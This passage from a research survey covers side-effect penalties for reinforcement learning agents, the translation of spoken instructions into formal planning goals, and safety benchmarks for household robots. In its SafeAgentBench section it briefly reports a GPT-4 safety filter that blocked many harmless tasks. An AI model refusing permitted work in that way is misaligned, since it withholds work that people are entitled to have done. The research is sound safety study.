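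| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the last puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an ordinary learner.

### What other agents can still do

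Relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all measure what the agent itself can still do, so they can miss side effects that harm other agents. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still use it but shorter agents cannot.

They therefore define three kinds of side effect for STRIPS planning. A *fluent side effect* is a change the plan makes to a fluent (a fact that can change) when the goal did not require it. A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but no longer can. A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent can no longer achieve its goal in the way it intended, even if another way remains.

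Their main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on every cell it visits on the way to a factory. Animals cannot enter the oily cells. If the truck drives straight there, a beaver can no longer reach a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon can no longer reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that cleans the right ones blocks only one of the three goals. The raccoon then has to take a different path to the fountain, which is a policy side effect but not a goal side effect.

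To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into ordinary planning with action costs. Once the planner has achieved the original goal, a special action saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to achieve each of the other agents' possible goals, using only that agent's actions and restoring the saved state between attempts. Giving up on a goal adds its weight to the plan's cost, as in Percassi and Gerevini's translation of preferences. The lowest-cost complete plan therefore begins with actions that achieve the original goal while interfering as little as possible with the other agents' goals.

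They tested the translations on problems from four domains. Added up over the ten distinct problems, which together list 52 plans and 27 goals of other agents, the results are:

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Others' plans blocked | Others' goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Plans blocked | – | 11 | – |
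| Goals blocked | – | – | 1 |

Changing fewer facts could do more harm. On one problem, a plan that changed two facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan, which changed six, had left achievable. Protecting others' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds of planning per problem, compared with half a second or less for ordinary planning.

The method still requires someone to list what others might want to do, though not what the agent might damage. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones even more. The planner also considers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends. Its model must include whether the vase is broken, and hand-written planning models often omit such facts. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that unstated requirements may become an important problem for future planners.

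### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. An agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns often lie nearby and are easily disturbed, but they do not affect the reward. The side-effect score compares where green cells are after the episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. In their experiments, agents trained only on the reward did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

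Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. They used one auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from observations the agent had collected while moving at random. They compared it with PPO trained without a side-effect penalty:

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
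|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |

A simple penalty for differences from the starting state reduced side effects more on two of the three tasks without random sources, but those agents earned less reward. On the task with random sources, they usually earned no reward and moved erratically. Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on, so these figures do not show how well the behaviour carries over to new ones. In a separate experiment on the easy task, with a new level for every episode, attainable utility preservation still caused fewer side effects than PPO. When Turner and colleagues increased the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving, as the robot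 in the six-cell room would.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal, aiming to reuse the safety agent across tasks. This training requires a signal that identifies side effects, which the designer of a new robot may not have.

### Inferring preferences or asking about them

Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could use the state in which it finds a room to infer what people want preserved. If a busy room contains an intact vase, people have presumably taken care not to knock it over, so the agent should too. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the method assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to suit their preferences. They expect an agent using the method to interfere where things change on their own, because its baseline is the starting state.

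An agent can also ask its supervisor what it may change. In a 2018 method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, the designer describes the state by a set of features and specifies some that the agent may change. The agent then selects questions to ask about the others. In the six-cell room, it could move freely and would have only one question, whether it may break the vase. Both methods depend on the features, so an agent whose model has no feature for the vase can neither infer that people value it nor ask about it.

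### Can a penalty do without human values?

The main objection to general penalties is that physical change alone does not determine what counts as harm. Breaking an egg and breaking a vase are both irreversible, and one is part of the task only because people want it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Klassen and colleagues similarly hold that whether an effect is negative depends on the people or agents it affects.

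Relative reachability with equal weights can give a larger penalty for cleaning a floor than for breaking a vase, because the penalty depends on how many states become unreachable. Suppose a room contains three crumbs and a vase, and the robot can remove crumbs but not put them back. Ignoring the robot's position, there are sixteen states. Breaking the vase makes eight of them unreachable, a penalty of 0.5, while sweeping up all three crumbs makes fourteen unreachable, a penalty of 0.875.

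The task reward can offset the penalty for changes that the task requires. If the reward for a clean floor is large enough, a robot will accept the penalty for removing crumbs but still avoid breaking a vase, which brings no reward. The task reward does not rank the harms of two routes to the same goal. For that, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. The measure would then depend on human values, but people would not have to foresee each way of causing damage.

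Turner and colleagues reply instead that the designer's reward is a first attempt, which somebody will correct after seeing the robot's mistakes. Until then, the penalty only has to keep the correct goal achievable, and it can do so without identifying harm. An unnecessary detour around some crumbs is a small loss, but a broken machine remains broken after the correction. This is a good argument for caution when the designer is uncertain, but it helps little with harms that leave the agent's options intact, such as frightening a worker.

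### Work from 2024 to 2026

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses a gap in earlier work, side effects that arise only from several agents' combined actions, such as two robots together blocking a corridor. It divides the joint penalty into a penalty for each agent so that the agents can plan separately.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from learned values to arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty weight λ while the system is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This adjustment replaces the search for a weight high enough to protect the vase but low enough to let the robot move, although someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

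*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) studies software agents that call tools. It cites as forerunners relative reachability and a 2021 method that learns which actions are reversible from the order in which observations occur. For example, an intact vase can come before shards but not after them. The paper also tested whether examples of wrong tool calls improve small agents, and found no gain over training on correct examples alone. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

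## Translating instructions in ordinary language into formal goals

The planners and learners described so far receive a formula, a reward function or a target state that a specialist has prepared. People give orders to a household robot in ordinary language, which must first be translated into one of these forms. Since 2023, researchers have mostly done this with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

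### One instruction, several door rules

Suppose a kitchen robot hears "put the milk in the fridge, and don't leave the door open". The milk is on the counter and the fridge is shut. A translator could write this in PDDL:

```
(:goal (in milk fridge))
(:constraints
   (always-within 2 (open fridge) (not (open fridge))))
```

or this in LTL:

◇□in ∧ □(open → (○¬open ∨ ○○¬open))

Both versions require the milk to be in the fridge at the end, and the door to be shut at most two actions after any moment when it is open. But the English sentence does not mention a deadline. It could also mean that the door must never be open, or that it must be shut at the end. Here are three plans:

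- **Plan A:** pick up the milk, open the door, put the milk in, shut the door.
- **Plan B:** open the door, pick up the milk, put the milk in, shut the door.
- **Plan C:** pick up the milk, open the door, put the milk in.

| Reading | PDDL | LTL | Acceptable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| never open | `(always (not (open fridge)))` | □¬open | none |
| shut at the end | `(not (open fridge))`, in the goal | ◇□¬open | A, B |
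| shut soon after each opening | `(always-within 2 …)`, as above | □(open → (○¬open ∨ ○○¬open)) | A |

The user cannot have meant the first reading, because the milk has to go through the door. For that reading, a planner would report that no plan exists, which at least reveals the mistake. Under the other two readings, the planner returns a plan, and nothing in its output shows whether the translator chose the right one. Without the deadline, the third rule becomes □(open → ◇¬open), which a finite plan satisfies exactly when the door is shut at the end.

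"Leave" can also mean "walk away from". In that sense, the door may be open only while the robot is at the fridge. This rules out plan B, in which the robot fetches the milk from the counter while the fridge door is open. It allows plan C, because that plan ends while the robot is still at the fridge.

The translator also has to decide whether the robot must shut a fridge that somebody else left open, whether it should still deliver the milk if the door won't shut, and whether "the door" means the fridge door or the kitchen door.

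### From fixed sentence patterns to language models

One early approach was to restrict users to fixed English sentence patterns. In 2008, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas translated a structured form of English into temporal logic and generated robot controllers from the formulas. Users settle the meaning of an instruction by choosing a pattern, but they have to learn the patterns first.

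An LLM accepts any wording, so the model rather than the user determines how an ambiguous instruction is read. *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well versions of GPT-3.5 turn English instructions into PDDL goals for stacking blocks and for household tasks. When the instruction explicitly described each block's position, 99% of the goals were correct, compared with only 52% when it listed the blocks of each stack in order, because the model often got the order wrong if the list ran from top to bottom.

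Xie and colleagues also gave the model the instruction "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4." It wrote a correct goal in 99% of cases. Without the second sentence, it wrote goals that placed both books somewhere new, which Xie and colleagues call technically correct but possibly not what the user intended. Even with the second sentence, a goal that covers only the final state would let a planner move Book4 and then put it back, as with the paycheck in the PDDL manual's example.

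The model also invented objects and added unnecessary conditions. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a scene without oranges, it made up two oranges. For "clean up the kitchen", 90% of its goals contained the required conditions, but only 35% contained them without unnecessary ones. A planner tries to satisfy every condition in the goal, including the unnecessary ones.

LLM+P, another system from 2023, uses an LLM to write the whole problem file. According to *L3M+P* (2025), the LLM receives the planning domain and descriptions of the initial state and the task, and an ordinary planner then solves the resulting problem. *L3M+P* extends this approach so that the robot keeps its own record of the current state and the user no longer has to describe it.

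### Naming the places and translating the order

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands into LTL in three steps. A command might be to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank.

1. An LLM finds the phrases that refer to places, here "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
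2. The system compares each phrase with the entries in a map database and chooses the entry closest in meaning. In this example, the two entries are *walmart* and *chase*.
3. It replaces the places with letters, and a second language model translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into ◇A ∧ (¬A U B). The system then puts the names back in.

The model in the third step receives no place names, so it can learn from commands about any city and work in a new one without retraining. The first two steps were each about 98% accurate, and the whole system correctly translated 82% of commands in 21 cities it had not been trained on.

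Lang2LTL handles only navigation, but the same division into steps applies to the fridge instruction. The second step would determine whether "the door" means the fridge door or the kitchen door, and the third would determine when it has to be shut. If two places match a phrase equally well, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the user instead.

They also tested the system on a four-legged robot in two buildings. Of the 58 commands they list, it handled 52 correctly. Twelve of those 52 were impossible, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter", and the robot correctly did not start. All six failures were translation errors on unfamiliar patterns. For instance, the system correctly translated "at least five times" but not "at least six times".

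Later tests suggest that naming is harder than these figures imply. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports high accuracy on text that already contains placeholders, but notes that this overstates how well a complete system works. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested translators on written requirements with nested temporal conditions. Lang2LTL produced a formula with the right meaning in 2.1% of cases, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so in 14.7% even after seeing five examples. The LLMs failed mostly because they used proposition names that did not match the ones provided. The paper's own system reached 27.8%.

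### Output that parses, output with a plan, and correct output

To score a translation, researchers need to decide when two formal goals mean the same thing. In a world with only two blocks, A and B, and a robot hand, the goal "A is on B" is equivalent to "A is on B, B is on the table and the hand is empty", because the first condition guarantees the other two. With a third block, the goals differ because the hand could be holding that block.

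*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that contains 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct PDDL problem. For three planning domains, its algorithm checks whether a generated PDDL problem is equivalent to the correct one. The algorithm adds to each problem's goal every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states, then checks whether the two problems are identical apart from the names of objects.

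Zuo and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o without examples, 96.1% of the output was valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner can solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 70% of the outputs could therefore be solved but did not match the description. An evaluation that only checked whether a planner found a plan would have counted all of these as successes.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. The models often added object types that the domain did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored these extra types. The benchmark also contains errors. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that in one of the three domains, half of the English descriptions (3,086) contradict their reference solutions, so a model that translates one of them faithfully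 is marked wrong.

Newer models do much better on a narrower task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a planning domain, a list of objects and a goal written in ordinary language by an employee of their company, which uses planning to test video games. The models only had to translate the goal into PDDL, and their accuracy ranged from 92% to 96%.

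Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the domain provided, and the correct response was to decline. One of these was the maintenance goal "keep the game playing for 60 minutes in a row". Each model instead wrote a formula for two to four of these 45 goals. The expressible goals include "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible", although the goal field can hold only the amount, so a translation that drops "as fast as possible" counts as correct.

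A model can also review its own translation, but this can introduce errors. In tests by Vaccarino and colleagues with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-review damaged 11.8% of the correct translations. Their alternative uses fixed checks, such as whether the file declares as many objects as the text mentions, and accepts a revision only if it reduces the number of problems found. This method damaged 1.3% of the correct translations and raised average accuracy across logic, constraint programming and planning benchmarks by 12.9 percentage points over unrevised output. These checks cannot establish whether an instruction means "shut at the end" or "shut within two actions", since both goals are well-formed and achievable.

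### Constraints, negation and "until"

*Planetarium* covers only goals about the final state, so it could test only one reading of the fridge instruction. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to simple planning problems, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. This often halved the success rate. For Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model they tested, the rate fell by around 30%.

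PDDL3 has a field for constraints, but the models did worse with it than with plain PDDL. They made more syntax errors, and even after correcting these, they often misused the constraints field or left it out. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little PDDL3 in training. *CaStL* (2024) also reports a low success rate when LLMs write this field directly. Its system first rephrases each constraint as "never", "always" or "do not … until …", and then has the LLM write a short Python program that passes the constraint to the planner. To rephrase "don't leave the door open" this way, the system would have to choose one reading, and the user could check the new wording.

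Language models sometimes do better by writing a plan directly than by translating the instruction into a formal language. In tests by Huang and colleagues, direct planning was more successful overall than writing a formal problem for a planner. But when they replaced all the names with nonsense words, direct planning did far worse while translation held up, which suggests that the direct planners had partly relied on memory. When they also added constraints, the success rate of translation fell by two thirds or more.

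These tests did not examine negation separately. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors in a set of failed translations, some of which contained several:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| proposition formulated wrongly | 29 |
| formula can be true although the requirement is violated | 23 |
| temporal operator missing | 18 |
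| proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| operator used wrongly | 6 |

The list has no category for "keep", but a missing temporal operator can turn "keep the door shut" into "¬open". In LTL, a formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state, so the robot could satisfy it and still leave the door open afterwards.

In an example from aerospace requirements in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o made a related mistake by treating "unless" as a simple negation and leaving out the "until" operator. Under the rule "keep the fridge shut unless the alarm sounds", a robot may open the fridge at any time after the first alarm if "unless" means "until", but only while the alarm is sounding if it means "if not".

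Training on similar examples removes many of these errors. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which uses a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about, reports that models seldom drop a negation or confuse "until" with "eventually" after such training. They still have trouble with sentences that can apply to each agent separately or to the group as a whole.

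For some of these sentences, the correct answer is two formulas, one for each reading. Other tests accept only one. *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a formula as correct only if it matches what an expert intended, even if the sentence has other plausible readings. Such a test would reject one of two plausible readings of the fridge instruction, "shut at the end" or "shut soon after each opening".

### Household tasks as logical conditions

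Benchmarks for household robots avoid part of this problem by supplying the formal condition. BEHAVIOR, a collection of simulated household activities, defines each activity by logical conditions on the initial and final states. The goal of the fridge task would then be "the milk is in the fridge and the fridge is not open". Plans A and B would both pass, as would a plan that leaves the door open for an hour before shutting it.

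*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) covers both goals about states and temporally extended goals, which it expresses in LTL. The benchmark tests LLMs separately on four abilities: interpreting the goal, dividing it into subgoals, choosing a sequence of actions, and predicting what each action does. If a robot leaves the fridge open, the separate tests help show whether the model misunderstood the instruction or understood it but planned badly.

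### Standing rules apart from the instruction

A household that always wants the fridge shut should not have to repeat this with every order. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes a system that stores such rules separately and checks an LLM's proposed actions against them. It works as follows:

1. A translator turns each rule from English into an LTL formula.
2. The system joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
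3. While the LLM proposes actions, the automaton tracks what the robot has done so far and rules out actions that would break a rule.
4. The system then prompts the LLM again so that it can choose a different action.

In one demonstration, a robot was told to "deliver the book to the bookshelf" and had to obey ten rules at once. The prompt included an example plan that started at the bedside table, where the robot picks up the book. One rule was "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf", so the robot had to visit the bookshelf first instead of following the example.

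Another rule required the robot to go to the television if it had put the book on the bookshelf. No single action breaks this rule, so blocking actions cannot enforce it. The automaton can only show that the robot still has to go to the television. Such a rule in effect adds a second goal to the user's instruction.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which also expresses its safety rules in LTL. An LLM, separate from the one that plans, turns general rules into formulas about the robot's current surroundings. For example, it could turn a general rule about keeping food cold into a formula about a particular fridge, without anyone having to write that formula in advance. A control module then compares the proposed plan with these formulas and changes the plan where they conflict.

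In both systems, the rules take precedence over the instruction, as Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules did in 1994. Because the rules are stored separately, a specialist can check a fixed formula once and use it for every later instruction. RoboGuard's formulas depend on the surroundings, so a single check is not enough. A mistake in a standing rule lasts longer than a mistake in one instruction. If the translator turns "don't leave the fridge open" into "never open", the robot cannot put anything in the fridge, and the household will notice the same day. If it turns the rule into "shut at the end", the robot may leave the door open throughout a long cleaning job, and the checker will accept the plan.

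## Robot policies that take the sentence itself as the goal

The kitchen robot from the previous section can also work without a formal goal. Engineers can train a neural network that takes camera images and the sentence "put the milk in the fridge, and don't leave the door open", and outputs the arm's next movement. One part of the network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, another does the same for the images, and the rest computes an action from both. The robot carries out the action, takes new images and repeats, often several times a second. Researchers call such a network a *language-conditioned* policy.

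A program can check at any moment whether a robot has reached a goal state, but a sentence comes with no such check. How the robot responds to a sentence depends on which recordings the engineers paired with it, and with similar sentences, during training. If the people who demonstrated "put the milk in the fridge" always shut the door afterwards, the policy will probably shut it too, even if the user doesn't mention it. If they left the door open to save time between recordings, the policy will probably copy that. The policy also learns the demonstrators' habits about how fast to move, how close to pass to a glass and when to stop, without anyone having to write them down.

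### Labelling recordings afterwards

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, started from recordings, with no instructions attached, of people steering a simulated robot arm around a table and handling the objects as they liked. Lynch and Sermanet cut the recordings into short windows and used the last image of each as its goal, a form of hindsight relabelling. For less than 1% of the data, they also showed the video to untrained annotators and asked what instruction would get the robot from the first frame to the last.

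One encoder maps goal images to points in an abstract space, and another maps sentences to the same space. A single policy learns to imitate the recorded actions given a point from either encoder. It can therefore learn most of its movements from image goals, which are easy to obtain, and still follow sentences.

On 18 kinds of task, the policy succeeded 68.6% of the time when given sentences, compared with 66.4% for an earlier method given goal images. A policy trained only on labelled demonstrations of fixed tasks succeeded 20.0% of the time. When Lynch and Sermanet used a sentence encoder pretrained on large amounts of text, success rose to 74.1%, and the policy handled unfamiliar synonyms better, such as "shut" for "close".

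Unlike a goal image, the instruction "Open the drawer" doesn't specify where the arm and the other objects should end up. The policy copies how it handles them from the recordings it was trained on.

The annotators' question is about a change between two frames, so it also favours achievement goals. Suppose the robot holds a fridge door shut against a spring for two seconds. The first and last frames look alike, so an annotator has little reason to write "keep the door shut". Von Wright's act of preserving depends on what would have happened without the agent, and a video does not show that.

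### SayCan: useful times feasible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan, a system that carries out longer instructions as a series of short skills, such as picking up a can. At each step, it gives every skill two scores:

- **Usefulness** is the probability that a language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step for the instruction.
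- **Feasibility** is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot can complete the skill from its current state.

SayCan multiplies the scores, carries out the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of completed steps and repeats the process until "done" wins. Here is how this might work for the milk, with invented numbers and with the feasibility of "done" set to 1:

| Moment | Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
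|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | put the milk in the fridge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Start | pick up the milk | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.27** |
| Start | open the fridge | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Milk inside, door open | close the fridge | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Milk inside, door open | done | 0.40 | 1.00 | **0.40** |

At the start, the feasibility score corrects the language model, because the robot cannot put away milk it isn't holding. At the end, it makes the robot stop with the fridge door open. The language model scores closing the door higher than stopping, but closing it is difficult for the robot and stopping is easy. Multiplying the two scores does not distinguish a required step that might fail from an optional one.

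In a mock kitchen, people judged SayCan's plan correct for 84% of 101 instructions and its execution successful for 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. On the longest tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Both language models and robot policies have improved since these 2022 results.

Three people watched each video and judged whether the robot had achieved the task, which counted as a success if at least two said yes. The reward for training skills also depended only on whether the robot had carried out the command. A high feasibility score therefore predicts that the robot will carry out the command, but not that it will leave everything else undisturbed.

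For the skills that the robot learned by imitation, Ahn and colleagues also asked raters to mark episodes in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed objects unrelated to the skill, and left those episodes out of the training data. The raters could recognise a side effect that nobody had listed in advance. But leaving out bad examples only keeps the policy from copying them. The policy receives no penalty if it later knocks something over in a situation that the remaining recordings do not cover.

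### Vision-language-action models

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, did not use the list of skills. They took models that could already answer questions about images and trained them further on a mixture of web data and robot demonstrations. Thirteen robots had collected the demonstrations over 17 months in an office kitchen. RT-2 outputs each action as eight whole numbers. Six specify how the gripper should move and turn, one how far it should open, and one whether to end the episode. Brohan and colleagues called this a *vision-language-action model*, a term still in use.

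Web data helped RT-2 choose objects, such as a rock to use as a hammer or an energy drink for someone who was tired. But according to Brohan and colleagues, its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. This suggests that a model could learn from the web that glasses break, yet move past a glass no more carefully than the demonstrators did.

The policy should end the episode to signal success, and it learns when to do so from demonstrations. So "put the milk in the fridge" in practice means roughly "act until the scene looks like those in which demonstrators stopped". Like a STRIPS plan, the policy does not respond if the milk falls out after the episode ends.

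More recent systems combine such models with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, describes models that reason about safety before acting and separate low-level systems that handle matters such as collision avoidance. The company is also developing automated adversarial tests to find weaknesses. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, the successor model, Gemini Robotics 2, came out on 30 July 2026 with a new safety test called ASIMOV-Agentic.

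### Keep, avoid, wait and stop

Ahn and colleagues divided SayCan's test instructions into seven families. Their example for each asks the robot to fetch, move, put down or throw away something. They report that SayCan struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The system could handle some negations when the language model first wrote a short explanation of the request. For example, when asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, it chose a lime soda. They show a few such successes but give no success rate.

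In both requests, the negation only determines which object the robot should bring, so a rater can check the result at the end. "Don't leave the door open" restricts what happens along the way. A policy can learn to follow such an instruction only if its training data show how behaviour differs with and without it. If every demonstrator shut the door anyway, nothing in training makes the policy's behaviour depend on the second half of the sentence.

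Instructions to wait raise the problem of memory again, because a policy following "wait a minute, then shut the fridge" needs a clock or a record of earlier images in addition to the current one. "Keep the fridge shut" raises a different problem, because there is no natural moment for the policy to signal success.

A person can interrupt Lynch and Sermanet's policy at any time by typing a new instruction, such as "move your hand back slightly". The new sentence replaces the old one as the policy's input. If the old sentence included "don't leave the door open", the policy no longer receives that requirement unless the person repeats it.

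### Harmful orders

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine designs for household agents on 750 tasks in a simulator, 450 of them hazardous and 300 harmless for comparison. The agents chose from 17 ready-made actions, which a fixed program carried out, so the benchmark tests planning rather than the movements of a vision-language-action model.

In some orders, such as "Break the vase", the damage was the goal and not a side effect, so an agent could avoid it only by not carrying out the order. When GPT-4 chose the actions and the prompt did not mention safety, the most cautious design refused 10% of detailed hazardous orders, and most designs refused none. Designs that caused little damage did so mostly because they planned poorly.

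The same design refused 19% of orders in their most concrete form, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, but 48% in their most abstract form, such as "causing harm to property". GPT-4 was apparently better at recognising the danger when the text named it.

Another 50 tasks came with a safety rule, such as turning off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. This rule has the form of PDDL3's *always-within*. The best design completed 70% of these tasks safely, broke the rule in 11% and left 19% unfinished. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 check each planned step and stop the agent if the step looked unsafe. This filter blocked many harmless tasks and barely improved results on the tasks with rules. One likely reason is that no single step breaks the burner rule, as with the television rule in the previous section.

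### Precautions in the right order

Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate, but the plate is dirty. If it wipes the plate after putting the apple down, the final state is clean but the apple has touched the dirt. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue against judging safety by the final state. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) similarly requires every action, as well as the final state, to be free of hazards.

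IS-Bench contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. Each safety condition is triggered by a risky action. About a quarter must hold before that action; for example, the plate must be clean before the apple touches it. The others must become true afterwards; for example, the stove must be off after the robot has used it. A run counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task and satisfies every condition it triggers.

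Lu and colleagues set no deadline for conditions of the second kind. A robot can therefore leave the stove on while it does other chores and still pass by turning it off at the end. The two-step rule in SafeAgentBench would not allow this, so "don't leave it on" means different things in the two benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues tested each model with three prompts. The first contained a general reminder to consider hazards, the second told the model to list the risks before planning, and the third stated the actual safety conditions. In each cell, the first number is the share of tasks completed and the second the share completed safely:

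| Model | General reminder | List risks first | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% / 33.8% | 67.5% / 40.0% | 76.3% / 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

Under a conventional test, GPT-4o would count as succeeding in 81.3% of tasks with the general reminder, but it broke at least one safety condition in more than half of those successes.

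With the general reminder, GPT-4o took only 16.7% of the precautions needed before the risky step, but 81.5% of those needed after it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can infer from its own list of actions that the stove is still on, but has to notice the stain in the image. When the prompt stated the conditions, the figures rose to 94.1% and 90.0%. Lu and colleagues conclude that these models fail mainly at noticing risks, rather than at acting on risks they know about.

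The simulation has no people who move about or interfere, and, like SafeAgentBench, it gives the models ready-made skills. The models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Judging an instruction before acting

*Semantic safety* refers to the many common-sense limits that depend on what objects are and who is present. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the examples of not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. Their ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognize when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They generated the situations partly from hospital injury reports and partly by having models add hazards to photographs of homes and offices.

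They also tested *constitutions*, written rules placed at the beginning of the model's prompt. A language model generated many of these rules from the dangerous situations, and an automatic procedure then amended them. For one constitution, the amendments raised agreement with the benchmark's desirability labels from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for all robots, because the right rules depend on the setting. For example, a demolition robot may have good reason to pick up a chainsaw, unlike a robot clearing a dinner table.

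An agreement rate of 84.3% measures judgements about instructions, not a robot's behaviour. A robot could correctly reject "leave the stove on" and still fail to turn the stove off while following a harmless instruction.

The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), covers more than individual instructions. One part is about risks and the severity of injuries, another gives the model the limits of a particular robot body, and a third uses video. The benchmark also tests whether a model responds to an imminent accident. This is close to the part of Asimov's First Law about harm through inaction, which Weld and Etzioni left out in 1994. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers. According to *ARC*, models did worse on the benchmark with video than with text, small models running on the robot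 did worse than large ones in the cloud, and no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body.

### Cost limits during training

*SafeVLA* (2025) adds safety constraints while training the vision-language-action model itself, using the constrained reinforcement learning described earlier. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), the usual approach in this area applies a Lagrange multiplier to the expected total cost. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft objective, and argues for a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs and needs no further training.

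Training a physical robot by trial and error is also dangerous, because the robot learns by making mistakes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that these mistakes have quite different physical consequences from those of a text generator. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action. The algorithm uses these predictions to estimate progress and the risk of collision.

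*ShieldVLA*, from September 2026, uses a learned safety value related to the reach-avoid value of Hsu and colleagues. Training maximises the task reward while the robot is in states that this value classifies as safe, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. On five benchmarks, the paper reports 57% lower safety costs on average and a task success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. These results suggest that safety and performance need not always conflict, but some safety cost remains, so the learned value does not act as a hard limit.

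### Learned common sense or explicit rules

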